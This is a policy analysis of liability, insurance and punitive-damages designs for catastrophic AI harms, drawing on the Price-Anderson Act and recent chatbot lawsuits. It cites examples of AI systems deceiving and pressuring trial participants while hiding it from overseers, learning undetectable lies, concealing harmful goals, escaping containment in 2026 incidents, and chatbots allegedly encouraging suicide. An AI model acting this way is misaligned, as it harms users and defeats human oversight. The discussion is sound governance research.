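Other developers or taxpayers could pay for the part of a catastrophe that neither the responsible developer nor its insurer can cover. American nuclear power has had such an arrangement since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, and most proposals for AI borrow from it. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, give two reasons for the law. Congress wanted money to be available to the public after an accident and wanted to reassure private companies that feared enormous claims, but neither reason was about making reactors safer.

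### How the Price-Anderson Act works

A reactor's owner takes on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Compensation comes from several sources in a fixed order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out with current figures.

The owner's private insurance pays first, up to $500 million per site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells this cover. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors.

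If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large reactors must contribute, wherever the accident happened. Each owes up to $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5%. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the first $500 million and these contributions total at most about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. If the damage exceeded that total, Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims further, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

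Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. This limit protects utilities that had nothing to do with the accident, but victims may have to wait.

In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million for nuclear accidents on top of private insurance. By the early 1980s there were enough reactors to share the cost, and operators' payments had replaced the government's promise for large reactors.

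### What it did for victims and for safety

The Act's largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action. The NRC reports that the total, including legal costs, was about $71 million. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The Act has worked well for small claims, but no accident has ever drawn on the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work for large ones.

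The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion. European limits can be much lower. According to Tran, the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, requires layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

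The second layer gives an operator very little reason to be careful. A company with one reactor that caused a $16.3 billion accident would pay at most $166 million of it, about 1%, and the owner of a reactor with a perfect safety record would pay the same. The careless company would also lose its reactor and perhaps its licence, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives more credit to the institutions that grew up around the insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the plants themselves, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute showed them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating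 officer.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay to insure against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a $90 billion accident, insuring the part above $16.3 billion would cost about $740,000 per reactor each year, which is less than the average premium. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it would cost about $7.4 million. Supporters reply that victims get a dependable source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

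### Five designs for AI

Trout proposes making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. This would reduce the number of lawsuits and stop one disaster from triggering the policies of hundreds of deployers. But it would excuse a deployer from liability even if its carelessness contributed to the disaster. Trout accepts this because deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

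*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure risks that no private insurer would accept. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk, and the government would cover the damage.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) instead proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each rival's share would depend on its own riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue.

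*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer with the frontier companies' own money at stake. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research. Shipowners have run mutuals for about 170 years, and these mutuals can call on members for extra money after a bad year.

Gregory Allen's September 2026 CSIS paper comes closest to Price-Anderson. Each developer would keep part of the risk and an industry pool would pay next, with the federal government as a backstop. Allen wants Congress to prepare this backstop now but wait for better data on AI incidents before settling the details. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) also proposes three layers, but its industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, which developers can mostly pay for themselves.

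| Design | Who pays, in order | Does payment depend on risk? | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped, exclusive liability (Trout) | The developer's insurer, then the developer, up to the cap | Yes, if the insurer can price it | A separate government scheme |
| Government insurer (Trout) | Developers pay fees in advance; the government pays for the damage | Yes, using experts' estimates | Nobody can pay if the disaster overwhelms the government too |
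| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | The responsible developer, then its rivals | Yes, using a formula | Victims bear the loss once the rivals run out of money |
| Mutual insurer (Dattani) | The members' pooled money | It can, if safer members contribute less | Ordinary liability for the responsible developer |
| Federal backstop (CSIS) | The developer, then an industry pool, then the government | Left open | Congress decides, if the federal layer has a limit |

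### A $200 billion loss under each design

Suppose that one of five developers causes a $200 billion loss and a court holds it strictly liable. The following figures are assumptions:

- The responsible developer can pay $60 billion, and its four rivals can pay at least $140 billion between them.
- Private insurers sell it at most $20 billion of cover and pass on everything that a precaution saves them.
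- The five members of the mutual each promise up to $10 billion.
- In the CSIS design, the developer pays the first $500 million, the five companies split a $30 billion pool equally, and the developer owes nothing more. An industry report that CSIS cites suggests the $500 million and a pool in the "low tens of billions".

The table's last column shows how much the developer gains each year from a precaution that cuts the chance of this loss from 0.4% to 0.2%. Society gains $400 million a year from the same precaution.

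| Design | Responsible developer pays | Insurers or rivals pay | Government pays | Victims go without | Developer's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance or pooling | $60 billion | $0 | $0 | $140 billion | $120 million |
| $200 billion cap, $20 billion insured | $60 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $120 billion | $160 million |
| $20 billion cap, all insured | $0 | $20 billion | $0 | $180 billion | $40 million |
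| Shared residual liability | $60 billion | $140 billion | $0 | $0 | $120 million |
| Mutual insurer | $60 billion | $40 billion | $0 | $100 billion | $120 million |
| CSIS backstop | $6.5 billion | $24 billion | $169.5 billion | $0 | $13 million |
| Government insurer | Only its fees | $0 | $200 billion | $0 | $400 million if the fee tracks the risk exactly; nothing if it is flat |

If the precaution costs $150 million a year, the developer buys it only under the $200 billion cap or with an accurately priced government fee. The CSIS backstop compensates every victim in full but leaves the developer with almost no financial incentive to prevent the disaster. A much larger private layer would strengthen that incentive, as would pool contributions that rose with a developer's risk.

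Shared residual liability also pays every victim. It doesn't change the responsible developer's calculation, because the developer loses its $60 billion either way. Any extra deterrence must come from its rivals.

### Whether rivals would monitor one another

In the example, the precaution saves the rivals $280 million a year in expected payments. The developer values it at $120 million, which is $30 million less than it costs, so everyone would be better off if the rivals paid the difference.

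Suppose the rivals' shares of the bill are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so they save $112 million, $84 million, $56 million and $28 million. Any of the three largest could pay the $30 million alone and still save money, but each would prefer that another paid. For a precaution costing $350 million, no rival would make up the difference alone, and at least three would have to agree to share it.

The rivals would have to find out how safe the developer was before paying anything. Nuclear utilities could tell each other about their problems fairly freely because most of them served different areas. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a company that let a rival's engineers examine its security would give away valuable information.

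The guaranty associations that Friedman takes as a model are not encouraging either. In *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), Lee, Mayers and Smith found that American property insurers with outside shareholders moved into riskier investments after states set up these associations, while mutual insurers did not. The associations generally charged members according to how much insurance they sold, so Friedman's risk-based shares might work better. But computing power and revenue measure a developer's size more than its care, so a developer that improved its safeguards might still owe the same share.

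Moral hazard is a smaller problem under the proposal in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025), because rivals would normally pay only after the responsible developer had exhausted its own money. Friedman worries that this rule might destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough. Alternatively, rivals could start paying at a fixed threshold, and the responsible developer would have to repay their money as a loan. Friedman hopes that shared costs would also lead developers to build and share safety tools, since a tool that made a rival safer would reduce everyone's expected bill.

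Shared costs could have a worse effect in court, because rivals that must pay the excess would want the judge to find that the developer was not liable or that the damages were small. They might lend the developer their experts or resist disclosing their own evidence, which could lower q, the chance of liability. Friedman concedes that the threat has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable.

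A mutual reduces free-riding because all members pay for one team of inspectors, who can keep each member's secrets from the others. But the members also control the mutual. If they all find a safety standard expensive, they can vote to weaken it, and they have more reason to do so if the government will pay for losses above the mutual's limit.

### Whether antitrust law would allow it

Friedman expects genuine safety agreements to survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Agreements to share test results or pay for joint audits probably would survive, but an agreement to delay a model is much riskier.

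In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because a company cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers that agreed to slow down because the race was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

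*OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports a proposal that AI companies agree to limit the development of increasingly powerful models. Friedman suggests putting an explicit antitrust exemption in the law that creates the scheme. Without one, developers could safely cooperate on audits but not on limiting development, which might reduce their shared risk the most.

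A mutual would be in a somewhat better position, since federal law partly exempts the business of insurance from antitrust rules where states regulate it. But the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. If insurance were compulsory, the members could shut a competitor out of the market by refusing to cover it, and the competitor would probably sue.

### What a cap does to the largest developers

Trout argues that a cap need not weaken deterrence. A cap well above a company's assets does not reduce what is at stake for the company, and compulsory insurance increases it. Without a cap, premiums could become unaffordable. Trout suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would only reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

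When Trout wrote that in 2024, no independent AI developer was worth $200 billion. Anthropic is now worth about $1.4 trillion, so its shareholders could lose far more than the cap. In the earlier $500 billion example, the precaution was worth $1 billion a year to a strictly liable company that could pay in full. A $200 billion cap would cut that to $400 million. The company would still buy the precaution if it cost $150 million, but not if it cost $600 million, even though society would still want it to.

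The cap also affects whether the company releases the model at all. It would release it for anything above $550 million a year, rather than the $1.15 billion needed to justify the precaution and the remaining harm. Trout treats reduced activity mainly as harmful to innovation, while Weil considers it one of the main reasons to have liability.

Developers could not meet a requirement to insure themselves up to a $200 billion liability cap, because insurers could supply perhaps $20 billion of coverage. Lowering the cap to $20 billion would let them meet it, but a company with $200 billion in cash would then have much less to lose than it does today.

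The Price-Anderson Act deals with a similar problem at government nuclear sites, where the Department of Energy pays its contractors' damages in full. Contractors can still face fines for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. A cap on AI damages could likewise leave fines and prosecution in place.

### Whether a government can price the risk

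An accurate government fee would do more for deterrence than any of the other designs. If p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe and H the harm, then:

fee = p × H

saving from a precaution = Δp × H

Neither q nor A appears in the second line because the government charges for the risk before anything happens. No victim has to trace the harm to a developer, and the developer needs enough money to cover the fee but not the catastrophe. If the $500 billion catastrophe had a 0.4% chance of happening each year, the fee would be $2 billion. Halving the risk would cut the fee by $1 billion, so even a developer with $5 billion would spend $150 million on the precaution.

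Everything then depends on estimating p. Trout would have an agency estimate the harm from various disasters and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely they are. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The main part of the reward is:

score = ln(actual share giving an answer ÷ predicted share)

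Suppose experts are asked whether the chance of a certain disaster exceeds 0.1%. If 30% answer yes but the group predicted that only 15% would, a yes scores 0.69. A no scores −0.19, because 70% gave that answer and the group predicted 85%. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an expert's honest answer is also the one most likely to be more common than the group predicted.

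Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would make most respondents independent, and could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But honest experts can be wrong, and if their estimates ranged from 0.04% to 4%, the fee could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion.

The fee also needs to fall when a developer takes more care. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so they could influence its size but not how carefully the operator ran it. The fee Trout proposes would depend on the computing power used in training. Unless the survey also asked about safeguards, a careless developer would pay the same as a careful one that used the same amount.

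Some of the money would go back into safety research through quadratic financing, which rewards projects that many developers support. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but it adds nothing if a single developer gives $4 million. This would help fund research that benefits everyone, which liability does little to encourage.

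The government already does part of this estimation for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury describes a detailed imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them, as AI Frontiers explains. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would improve estimates of H, but setting a premium also requires p, which an imaginary scenario can't reveal.

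Even a government that can estimate a risk may not charge for it. From 1996 to 2006, most American banks paid nothing for federal deposit insurance, because the law barred the agency from charging well-run banks while its fund was full. CSIS also cites evidence that the terrorism programme acts as a subsidy and encourages risk-taking, which is why Allen prefers the nuclear model.

Allen argues that a backstop would cost nothing if private insurance turned out to be enough, since it would never pay out. That is true of the payments, but a backstop that developers get for free can make them less careful from the day Congress promises it, which may make a disaster more likely.

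The law would also need to define a disaster in advance. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether a war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake, before settling in January 2024. Allen would have Congress specify the kind of model failure, the size of the loss and the official who decides. Several of the worst cases, such as a pandemic that began with advice from an unidentified chatbot, might still fall outside that definition.

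### Rescues that nobody has promised

Developers may expect government help even if Congress creates no scheme. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then withdrew the idea within a day. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that officials had ruled it out. Quartz reported that Sacks, then AI czar, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and argued that other companies would replace any that failed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither needed nor wanted a backstop.

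A few weeks later Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats such remarks as early signs of a bailout campaign. Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested in a letter that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to step in.

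These arguments were about debts and falling investment, not damages. Rescuing a developer that had killed thousands of people would be much less popular, and the administration has since refused to shield developers from liability. Sacks's argument that competitors can replace a failed laboratory is reasonable if only one fails, but weaker if a disaster frightens investors away from all of them.

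Who receives the money matters for deterrence. If the government pays victims only after the developer has lost everything, the developer has as much to lose as before. If it protects the shareholders, they have less reason to pay for safety. Let b be the chance of such a rescue. A strictly liable developer that could not pay in full would then expect to lose:

(1 − b) × A

For a developer with $100 billion, the $150 million precaution is worth buying only if the developer expects to lose at least $75 billion. It will therefore skip the precaution if it thinks the chance of a rescue is above 25%, even if no official has promised one.

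Congress has limited companies' liability after a disaster before. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, a new law capped claims against the airlines at the amount of their insurance and gave the industry $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Victims' families could claim from a public fund if they gave up the right to sue the airlines. The terrorists were to blame, so the airlines had a better case for help than a careless AI developer would. But if several million jobs or the country's military systems depended on that developer, Congress might again decide it could not let the company fail.

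Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise not to rescue developers, and so already carry the risk without charging for it. A compulsory fee would make developers pay something for this protection, but it would also entitle them to a rescue that they can now only hope for.

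## Can courts charge developers for a catastrophe that nearly happened?

Weil wants courts to charge developers for risk after a small accident, whereas a government fee would charge them before anything went wrong. If a model causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would have to pay for both the harm and the risk.

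The second payment would be punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. Economists have long favoured using them to make up for lawsuits that never happen. If only one victim in four wins compensation, a court can restore the full incentive by awarding each winner four times the harm. That corrects for a low q, the chance of liability. Weil wants punitive damages to correct for a low A as well. A developer with $50 billion could not cover the harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe, but it could pay damages for creating a small risk of one.

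### The formula

Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures others into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. Some participants become seriously ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but could not have been confident that any failure would be this limited. A failed attempt to make a biological weapon could also count as a near miss, for example if the pathogen made a few people sick but did not spread.

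*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives figures for the clinical trial. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm was $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

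Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the money when a system has harmed people in different ways:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N, $2 billion in the example, is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so CP ÷ CT is the plaintiff's share of that total.

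The last two terms, EP and EA, are elasticities, which measure how closely the small harm and the large risk are linked. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's kind of harm would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would lower that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

Suppose the same system also makes arithmetic mistakes that overcharge patients by $30 million. The elasticity is 1 for precautions against deceiving participants and 0.2 for precautions against billing mistakes. The average, weighted by harm, is 0.4.

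| | Deceived participants | Overcharged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $10 million | $30 million |
| Elasticity | 1 | 0.2 |
| Punitive damages if the court ignores elasticity | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Punitive damages under Weil's formula | $1.25 billion | $750 million |

The total is $2 billion either way, but Weil's formula gives most of it to the people whose injuries reveal more about the danger.

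### Fixing only the small accidents

The elasticities and the fixed total are meant to stop developers from removing the accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. Suppose a court instead awarded every victim fifty times the compensation, which also comes to $2 billion here. A developer that eliminated the billing mistakes would avoid $1.5 billion in punitive damages, even if the fix did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

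Under Weil's formula, the same fix would save only the $30 million in compensation. N would still be $2 billion, and the deceived participants would receive all of it. The developer could lower N only by reducing the risk of catastrophe.

However, this works only if some payable harm remains. If the developer eliminates all of it, nobody can sue and the developer pays nothing, however large N is. For example, the developer might train the system by penalising every lie its staff detect. The system might become honest, or it might learn to tell only lies that nobody notices. The lawsuits would stop in both cases, but in the second the system would be at least as dangerous as before. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he worries about this kind of failure. The elasticities cannot prevent it, because a court would calculate them only after somebody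 had sued.

### Too few warnings, or awards too large to collect

The $20 million awards charge for the full risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the developer expected a 10% chance of one, it would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To charge for all of it, the court would have to award $20 billion. With w as the chance of a near miss:

total award = N ÷ w

Weil's formula gives this result if CT is the harm a reasonable person would have expected when the developer released the system. A 10% chance of $10 million in harm makes CT $1 million, so every award is ten times larger. But Weil also suggests that courts could add up the harm the system has actually done. That shortcut would undercharge the developer whenever a near miss was less than certain.

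The rarer near misses are, the larger each award must be, until awards exceed what the developer can pay. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil says that if a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the most that anyone can insure is $1 trillion, near misses must be at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe to keep awards within that limit. The real limit may be much lower than $1 trillion, which Weil chose partly because it is a round number. Some large states, including California and New York, also generally bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so the developer's own assets may be the limit.

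The earlier example of a developer with $50 billion shows what happens when near misses are too rare. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer refused to pay $150 million a year to halve the 0.4% chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, because the precaution was worth only $100 million to it. The table shows how much more the precaution would be worth to the developer if courts always awarded the right punitive damages.

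| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed to charge for the full risk | Extra yearly gain if the precaution also halves near misses | Extra yearly gain if near misses stay as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 4% | $50 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2% | $100 billion | $500 million | $0 |
| 0.4% | $500 billion | $100 million | $0 |

At 4%, near misses are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, the minimum ratio under Weil's rule. Below that, the developer still gains enough to justify this precaution, even in the bottom row, if it prevents near misses too. But if it prevents only the catastrophe, the developer gains nothing extra in the last two rows, because liability for a near miss would take all its money with or without the precaution.

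The award can also exceed a developer's assets even when the chance of catastrophe is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would lead to an award of about $110 billion if courts valued eight billion lives at the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million each and ignored future generations. At one in 100,000, the award would be $1.1 trillion, more than any developer could pay. Weil accepts that courts could not use his method to charge for a 5% chance of extinction.

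American wrongful-death law, strictly applied, would instead set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. In almost every state, damages compensate survivors for what they have lost, but not the dead person for losing the rest of their life, and extinction would leave no survivors. Weil doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would award nothing, but he wants states to change the rule because it also undervalues deaths in smaller disasters.

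A catastrophe that gives no warning is the hardest case. A capable system with harmful goals might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding. Trout doubts that courts could find enough small harms linked to the largest risks. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that developers would then have too little reason to prevent those risks. He would let a regulator forbid such systems, although he expects this to be very difficult politically.

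Weil has said elsewhere that he sees no strong reason to think warnings will be rare. The incidents of 2026 support this view for agents that escape their developers' control, because several occurred within months and none was catastrophic. They are much weaker evidence about systems that can hide their intentions, or about a pandemic that begins with a chatbot's advice.

The threat of damages could deter developers even if no near misses happened, provided developers expected them. But a company that thought its model was harmless would not expect an accident or a damages award, which is one reason Weil combines his proposal with compulsory insurance.

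### What the Constitution allows

Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct. Weil would remove that requirement, because even a careful developer can create a risk of harm that it could never pay for. He thinks courts are unlikely to agree. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, an economist at Stanford, argued decades ago that punitive damages should depend on the chance of escaping liability, but courts did not adopt their approach.

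Weil therefore looks to legislatures, although he admits that they nearly always make it harder to sue when they change tort law. Under a statute, developers would also know about the charge before the first accident, whereas judges can create such a rule only by deciding a case. But state legislatures cannot override the limits that the Supreme Court has found in the federal Constitution's guarantee of due process.

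In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against an insurer that had refused to settle claims against a driver, leaving him facing a judgment far above his policy limit. The Utah courts had also awarded the driver and his wife $1 million in compensation. The Supreme Court told courts to consider how bad the conduct was, how the punitive award compared with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law provided for similar conduct. It added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that if the compensation was already substantial, the limit might be an equal amount.

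The punitive damages in Weil's clinical trial example are 200 times the compensation. If a court allowed only nine times, the developer would pay $90 million instead of $2 billion, as if the chance of catastrophe had been 0.009% instead of 0.2%. The Supreme Court left room for higher ratios when especially bad conduct causes little economic loss, and suggested that they might be justified when an injury is hard to detect. But when Utah's highest court defended its award partly because State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases, the Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Economists' main argument for punitive damages is also that wrongdoers often escape punishment, so the ruling is a bad sign for Weil's extension of that argument.

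The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) may be an even bigger obstacle. A smoker's widow had won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in Oregon. The Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, because the defendant cannot contest their claims and the jury can only guess at their injuries. Colby (2008), in the *Yale Law Journal*, called the ruling revolutionary because American courts had routinely punished defendants for harming society as a whole.

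Juries may still consider danger to the public when they decide how bad the conduct was. They may also consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. A catastrophe that might kill everyone also threatens the plaintiff, but that argument would justify only a tiny award, because if the chance of extinction was one in a million, the plaintiff's expected loss was $13.70.

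Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court's demand that defendants have fair notice of the penalty. Even if it did, the ban on punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit would still apply. A developer could at least contest the estimate of N at trial, and a lawyer defending the award could argue that it punishes one dangerous decision rather than a series of injuries to those people. The Court might answer that injuries which never happened are even harder to measure than those of Oregon's other smokers.

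A legislature might do better to let the state collect the charge as a civil penalty for creating the risk. The limits on punitive awards to plaintiffs would not apply directly, although the Constitution also forbids fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests a more limited step, in which some of the punitive damages go to an AI safety fund.

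### Asking a jury for a tiny probability

Weil proposes that experts test a model for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the model could follow it, and the chance that it would do so if it could. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the model could take over enough computers to cause a $1 trillion disaster, and a 2% chance that it would try if it could. That route would add $200 million to N. The sum for all the routes would be a minimum, because the experts might have missed some.

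The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer trained or released the model, based on what the developer knew or should have known. After weeks of evidence about a system that lied to patients, jurors may find it hard to ignore what happened later. Weil thinks the failure can also help them by revealing what the developer should have known about the system. He adds that regulators must estimate the same risks earlier, with less information.

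But regulators can often work with a much rougher estimate. A rule that developers must isolate their agents during dangerous tests may make sense whether the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.01% or 1%, but the punitive damages would be $100 million in the first case and $10 billion in the second.

Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. Weil replies that errors matter little if juries are right on average, since developers respond to the damages they expect. That is true only if developers can pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $50 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award $10 billion or $90 billion. A developer with $50 billion would pay only $30 billion on average, because it could not pay the last $40 billion of the larger award.

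Trout also suspects that developers would see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety. In the clinical trial example, persuading the jury that the risk was 0.1% instead of 0.2% would save the developer $1 billion, as much as actually halving the risk. If expert witnesses cost $20 million and the precaution costs $150 million, the developer would save more by hiring the witnesses.

A stricter formula would leave less to the jury. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a checklist of warning signs, with punitive damages that rise by a fixed rule for each sign present. Weil considers the rule arbitrary, and points out that a court would still have to decide whether a system was, for example, "sorta kinda self-improving". He would accept a fixed formula in a statute if its inputs were easier to estimate, but he does not think researchers have found one.

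### Whether a 2026 incident would qualify

The Hugging Face breach is the best candidate, because stronger containment might have reduced both that harm and the risk of a more dangerous escape. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a much weaker candidate, because a clearer instruction not to submit forms would have prevented it but done little to prevent a catastrophe. Its elasticity would therefore be close to zero. The Medicare breach resembles the Hugging Face breach, but the Australian government would have to prove a loss that an American court would compensate.

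Under current law, Hugging Face would need to prove at least recklessness to win punitive damages in most states. Even under Weil's rule, the court would need answers to several difficult questions:

- What could the prototype have done outside the test, and what safeguards still stood in its way?
- Would it have pursued larger goals, or only tried to finish its task?
- What had OpenAI learned from earlier problems, such as the internal outage on 4 July?
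- How much payable harm should OpenAI have expected from the test, and how likely was a near miss?
- How far would better containment have reduced the risk of a catastrophe as well as the risk of this breach?

Experts might be able to test the encrypted prototype's abilities, but they would find it harder to establish what OpenAI should have believed in July, especially if the company kept no copy of the messages it deleted after the outage.

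The answers could greatly change the award. Suppose Hugging Face lost $2 million, a near miss was certain, and the possible catastrophe would have cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000, the punitive damages would be $10 million, or five times the compensation, which a court might allow. If it was one in 10,000, they would be $100 million, or fifty times the compensation. Under a limit of nine times, OpenAI would owe at most $18 million in punitive damages, which is less than four hours of its expected cash burn this year.

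Larger awards would also give developers a stronger reason to keep near misses secret, because disclosing one to the victim could turn a claim for a few thousand dollars into one for billions. So w in the formula is the chance that someone outside the company learns about the near miss and proves it, which may be far lower than the chance that it happens.

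## Have lawsuits changed what AI developers do?

Charging developers for near misses is still a proposal, so the best evidence of how they respond to liability comes from harm that has already happened. Since 2024, families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, delusions and violence, and the companies have added many safeguards. The suits also let courts decide whether a chatbot is a product and whether it caused the harm, both of which affect q, the chance of liability.

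### The chatbot suits

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She claimed the company had designed a dangerous product for children and failed to warn parents about it. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

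In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the Constitution might have protected. She did not decide whether the app had caused the death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered causation. The trial judge's ruling on what counts as a product doesn't bind other courts.

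Causation could be the hardest part of these cases, since American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and a death. *Raine v. OpenAI* may test the exceptions to that rule. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claimed that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that it had not caused his death.

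Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025. Four concerned deaths, and in the other three the users themselves claimed that ChatGPT had fed their delusions or caused a breakdown. The complaints alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch the model before a Google product.

Axios counted about a dozen suits of this kind against OpenAI by August 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the families, announced another three on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. One recent suit alleges a more direct causal link than most. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If there is still a record of the schedule, a doctor can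 compare it with safe practice.

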